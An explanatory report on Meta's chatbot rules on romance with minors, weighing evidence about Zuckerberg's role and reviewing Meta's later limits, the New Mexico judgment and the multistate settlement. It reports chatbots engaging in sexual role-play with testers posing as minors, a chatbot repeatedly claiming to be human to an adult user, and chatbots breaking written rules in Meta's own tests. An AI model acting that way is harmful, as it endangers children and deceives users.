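New Mexico filed its case against Meta before most of the internal messages about chatbots existed. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that on 7 November 2025 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won a dispute over bringing chatbot records into the case. Meta had called the request "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial. In January 2026 Torrez's office quoted some of the records in a filing and argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its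 safety staff's recommendations.

Sinha and Davis, on the safety staff, and Clegg wrote their objections themselves, so these are direct evidence of their views. Sinha did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Davis wanted safety staff to push for a block on adults creating them because "it sexualizes minors". Clegg worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used AI companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and he predicted a backlash from society.

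The filing contains only other people's accounts of Zuckerberg's views. The employee whose February 2024 message relayed his wish to keep explicit conversations from younger teens also wrote that Zuckerberg opposed adults using under-18 characters for romance. Zuckerberg therefore seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis about the specific practice they objected to.

The summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 is more critical and probably better evidence, since it was made to record the discussion. According to Reuters, it describes Zuckerberg as wanting to frame the narrative around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", make Meta "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". Without the proposal, it is hard to know how much he loosened. The quoted lines mention sexual content only for adults. But the summary is easier to believe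 because its reasoning closely matches what he told Patel and Stratechery a year later about trusting users and not ruling things out in advance.

The evidence on parental controls is less direct. The employee who wrote of a "Mark decision" against letting parents turn the chatbots off was repeating executives' account of Zuckerberg's decision. The message may well be accurate, but executives sometimes cite the boss to end an argument, and nothing in the message rules that out. In the same exchange, the employees mentioned the work on romance chatbots for under-18s, but they are not quoted as saying that Zuckerberg had ordered it.

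Two people told Horwitz that Zuckerberg found the chatbots boring. They described the same impatience with restrictions that appears in the February summary, and Meta had no comment on his directives. Unlike the summary, their account was anonymous and given from memory, and it does not identify which restrictions he disliked. He could have meant the limits on romance or refusals of harmless jokes.

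### Meta's reply

Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents clearly show Zuckerberg instructing that younger users should not have access to explicit AIs and that adults should not be able to create under-18 AIs for romantic purposes.

Stone is right that both instructions are in the February message, and anyone who uses the filing against Zuckerberg should mention them. But neither would stop a chatbot from having a romantic conversation with a 15-year-old as long as it avoided explicit sex, which is roughly what the Content Risk Standards allowed. Staff who turned Zuckerberg's reported instructions into rules could have written something like that text without disobeying him. This does not show that he approved the passage or ever saw it.

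Stone's reply does not address the controls that employees said they had wanted. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* includes a further statement in which Meta said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. Knowing this is useful, but it does not let parents turn the chatbots off.

The charge of cherry-picking is plausible in the ordinary sense that a plaintiff quotes the documents that help its case. The state therefore had every reason to quote a damaging message from Zuckerberg if it had found one, so the absence of anything written by him counts somewhat in his favor. This absence is weaker evidence than it might be because the state got access to chatbot records late, and because a chief executive can give instructions in a meeting without writing anything down.

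The trial verdict does not settle Zuckerberg's role in setting the limits on romantic chatbots either. A jury found Meta liable in March 2026, but Fortune (2026) described the case as being about misleading safety claims, child sexual exploitation and addictive design.

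## What Meta changed, and whether it is enough

In August 2025, Meta deleted the passages on romance with children, which changed what its reviewers could approve. Engineers still had to retrain or filter the chatbots to change their behavior. Over the next 14 months, Meta announced further limits, almost all for users under 18.

### The new limits for teenagers

The first change came on 29 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters story. Meta told TechCrunch that it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance, and to point them to expert help instead. It also temporarily limited teenagers to a selected group of characters meant for uses such as education and creative projects.

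Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokeswoman, acknowledged that the chatbots had previously discussed all these topics with teenagers in ways the company considered appropriate, and said Meta now saw this as a mistake. Her statement is hard to reconcile with Stone's account, in which the passages on children were stray notes that had always contradicted company policy. But Otway was speaking about several topics at once, so her remark is weaker evidence about romance than it would be if she had been asked about romance alone.

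In September, Business Insider obtained the guidelines that contractors were then using to judge the chatbots' replies. They prohibited advice to minors about intimate physical contact, and romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. A chatbot could still discuss child abuse, for example to educate someone. Contractors should now reject the kind of love scene with a teenager that the old standards had allowed. This is probably the most important of the rule changes, because the contractors' judgments are used in training.

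In October 2025, Meta previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the general assistant. Employees had asked for such controls in early 2024, but executives reportedly refused.

On 23 January 2026, before most parents could have used those controls, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to characters. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birthday or whom Meta's age-prediction software flagged as a suspected teenager. It was to last until Meta had a new version with built-in parental controls. There is no public sign that teenagers have regained access, and Meta's decision in August 2026 to stop people creating characters suggests that characters are no longer a priority.

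The pause is a stronger safeguard than a rule about romance because it does not depend on a chatbot following instructions. But teenagers can still use Meta AI, which also took part in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors when The Wall Street Journal tested it.

In July 2026 Meta introduced alerts that tell parents when a teenager's chats with its AI tools concern suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, 2026). ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) also mentions new emergency response features. An alert can bring in an adult who knows the child, which a list of helplines cannot do. But an alert does not help if the software misses the warning signs, and a teenager who knows about the alerts may decide to say nothing to the chatbot.

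In October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their teenagers have asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The list covers the previous seven days, and Meta launched the feature in the United States, Japan and other countries (CoRRiENTE, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*, 2026). Parents can also restrict what their teenagers do in the app (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

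Showing parents only the topics is a reasonable compromise. A 16-year-old may want to ask about sexuality, or about violence at home, without a parent reading every word. But parents can learn little from a topic label about how the chatbot behaved. "Relationships" could describe a question about a falling-out with a friend or a romantic role-play that the rules forbid.

### The rules for adults

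None of these measures protects adults. There is no public sign that Meta has changed its rules on romance with adults or on false information, or that it now forbids its chatbots from claiming to be human. The current standards are secret, so Meta may have made these changes without announcing them.

A teenager's account would now have no access to Big sis Billie, but an account like Thongbue Wongbandue's still would.

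Adults can decide for themselves whether they want romance from a chatbot, which is a good reason to treat it differently for them. That reason does not justify letting a chatbot claim to be human. An adult who enjoys romantic role-play loses very little if the chatbot admits to being software when asked. The hard cases are those in which the user has set up a story and wants the character to stay in it, but Wongbandue had not set up a story, and he repeatedly asked whether the chatbot was human.

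### Letters and an inquiry

Officials began pressing Meta the day after the Reuters story. Hawley opened his investigation and Markey wrote to Zuckerberg. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for knowingly harming children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on young people. The order sought information for a study and did not accuse Meta of breaking the law.

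These letters and orders may have sped up the changes, but none required Meta to alter a rule. The first known order that did came from a state court.

### The New Mexico judgment

In the first of the New Mexico case's two phases, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered what Meta had told young people about the risks of Facebook and Instagram. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The verdict was about misleading safety claims and does not decide whether Meta's chatbot rules were lawful.

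Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase in May without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for mental health treatment, and to change how its platforms work for minors.

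Chatbots take up little of the 68-page document. The only factual finding about them is a short paragraph stating that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to sexualized conversations with chatbots. It relies on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots and why this is dangerous for minors. The finding includes no failure rate and does not cover who wrote Meta's rules.

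Meta had spent much of the trial explaining that teenagers often get around its age checks and safety tools. Yet when the subject was chatbots, Biedscheid wrote, the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended. He considered such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". His reasoning also weakens Meta's complaint that the Journal's tests were manufactured, because a company that expects teenagers to evade its age checks should expect them to push a chatbot past its first refusal.

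The judge ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The first order goes further than the limit Meta adopted for teenagers in spring 2025, which still allowed kissing. The second would forbid the practice that Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis, of Meta's safety staff, had objected to in January 2024.

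"Prevent" is harder to satisfy than "prohibit". A written ban is enough to prohibit something, but Meta's chatbots had often broken written rules in the company's own tests. "Discuss" causes a different problem because, read literally, it could stop an adult from talking to Meta AI about abuse suffered in childhood, which the contractor guidelines of September 2025 do not seem to forbid.

The orders last five years and apply only in New Mexico. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told them that Meta could probably identify users in the state well enough from their internet addresses. Finding the minors among them is harder, although the judgment requires Meta to treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor until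 that person proves otherwise.

Biedscheid's orders cover Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, which he excluded because it does not recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reason is sensible when the danger is an adult predator, but less so for Meta AI, which is available inside WhatsApp and can start a conversation without a recommendation algorithm. The judgment does not make clear whether the chatbot orders cover Messenger, where Wongbandue met Big sis Billie, or the separate Meta AI app.

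Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico for teen mental* that Meta said it would appeal. If the company posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends. The chatbot orders may be vulnerable on free-speech grounds. Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, partly because doing so might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not discuss either objection in relation to chatbots. Section 230 seems the weaker objection to the chatbot orders, since Meta's own model writes the replies.

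While the orders are in force, Meta must report to the court every six months on its compliance with each of them. The judge declined to appoint an independent monitor, but the state can challenge Meta's reports and ask for penalties.

### The multistate settlement

Three weeks later Meta settled a separate lawsuit with 51 attorneys general, who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children. The California Attorney General announced the agreement on 26 August 2026, and a federal judge approved it the same day. Meta put the settlement's cost at about $18 billion over ten years. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the exhibits and got a maximum of $17.2 billion.

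The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day by default, shuts them out of most features from midnight to 6 a.m. and hides like counts. It apparently contains no rule on what a chatbot may say to them. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who was not part of the agreement, said he had hoped it would include his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Torrez was comparing the deal with his own victory, but published accounts of its terms support his point that the ban is missing.

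Some provisions could still affect chatbots indirectly. Messaging does not count toward the two-hour limit, and teenagers can keep messaging during the night block. If Meta treats a chat with its assistant as messaging, teenagers could keep talking to Meta AI after reaching the limit, and overnight.

The provisions on age are more helpful, because every rule for teenagers depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year, a commercial age-checking method may wrongly classify as adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. The limits for Meta's own methods start at 14% and 7% and tighten a year later. An outside tester must check whether the methods meet these limits. A method that just met the commercial standard would still treat one in ten 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and Meta's chatbots would presumably then apply the adult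 rules on romance to them.

The states also gave up a broad set of claims about the conduct alleged in their lawsuit, but kept any that arise from investigations listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general. That letter is not attached to the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those investigations concerns chatbots.

### Meta's case and the critics'

Meta argues that teenagers should get suitable protections by default and that parents should decide the rest. Meta (2026) described the settlement as part of "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". This approach has advantages. Families disagree about what a 14-year-old should discuss with a machine, and many teenagers use Meta AI for homework, so removing it from all of them to stop romantic chats would be excessive. Biedscheid himself wrote that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections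 for adolescents, though he was writing about the platforms generally.

He added that Meta made them during the litigation, and the critics' first complaint is about timing. Meta acted after the Journal's tests and again after Reuters' questions, and it announced the pause on characters ten days before the New Mexico trial began. Companies often fix problems only after someone points them out, which is better than leaving them, but Meta's own staff had pointed out these problems in early 2024. This suggests that publicity and lawsuits influenced the company more than internal warnings did.

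Critics also object to how much Meta leaves to parents. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, told Gioino that the multistate settlement was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". The same criticism applies to the topic lists and alerts, which work only if a parent sets them up and pays attention. It applies much less to the pause on characters and the ban on romantic role-play, which protect teenagers even if their parents do nothing.

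Meta's announcements describe what its chatbots should do and what parents can see, but not how often the chatbots still break the rules. Meta could check whether the new rules work by repeating its earlier internal tests on the current models and publishing the results, preferably with someone outside Meta running the tests.

### Who sets the rules now

Public information does not establish which office at Meta writes the behavior rules today. The October 2025 preview of parental controls carried the names of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, and its chief compliance and privacy officer, Michel Protti, signed the multistate settlement. These four executives have publicly put their names to commitments about teenagers, but that does not show that any of them approves the text reviewers use. If the New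 Mexico judgment survives the appeal, a court will have set part of that text there.

Even less is known about Muse, Meta's personal agent for adults, which the limits for teenagers do not cover. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg did not say what an agent's "legal and safety boundaries" are or who decides them. A rule that allows false statements could also do more damage in an agent that shops for its users than in a character that chats with them.

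Most of what Meta publishes on this subject is advice for parents and descriptions of its tools. The public learned of both the original standards and the revised contractor guidelines because someone gave them to reporters. Meta declined to show Reuters its updated standards. The New Mexico judgment orders Meta to show users regular links to its safety and help pages, but it does not order it to publish its chatbot rules.

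After the Reuters story, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argued for publishing such rulebooks because they are useful documentation. Publishing them would also help anyone testing the chatbots, because when Meta AI gives a 15-year-old a bad answer today, an outsider cannot tell whether the model broke the rules or followed them, and each case needs a different remedy.

Meta has reasons to keep its rules secret. Detailed examples could show people how close they can get to a limit before the chatbot refuses, and some entries would embarrass any company. Meta could manage the first problem by publishing the rules without the most sensitive examples. OpenAI has published a document of this kind, the Model Spec, since 2024. In 2018, Meta, then called Facebook, released the internal guidelines its moderators used to judge posts, about a year after the *Guardian* printed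 leaked extracts.

The embarrassment is arguably a reason to publish the standards. The entry about the eight-year-old stayed in them until a reporter asked about it. Meta would probably have removed it sooner if parents had been able to read the document.
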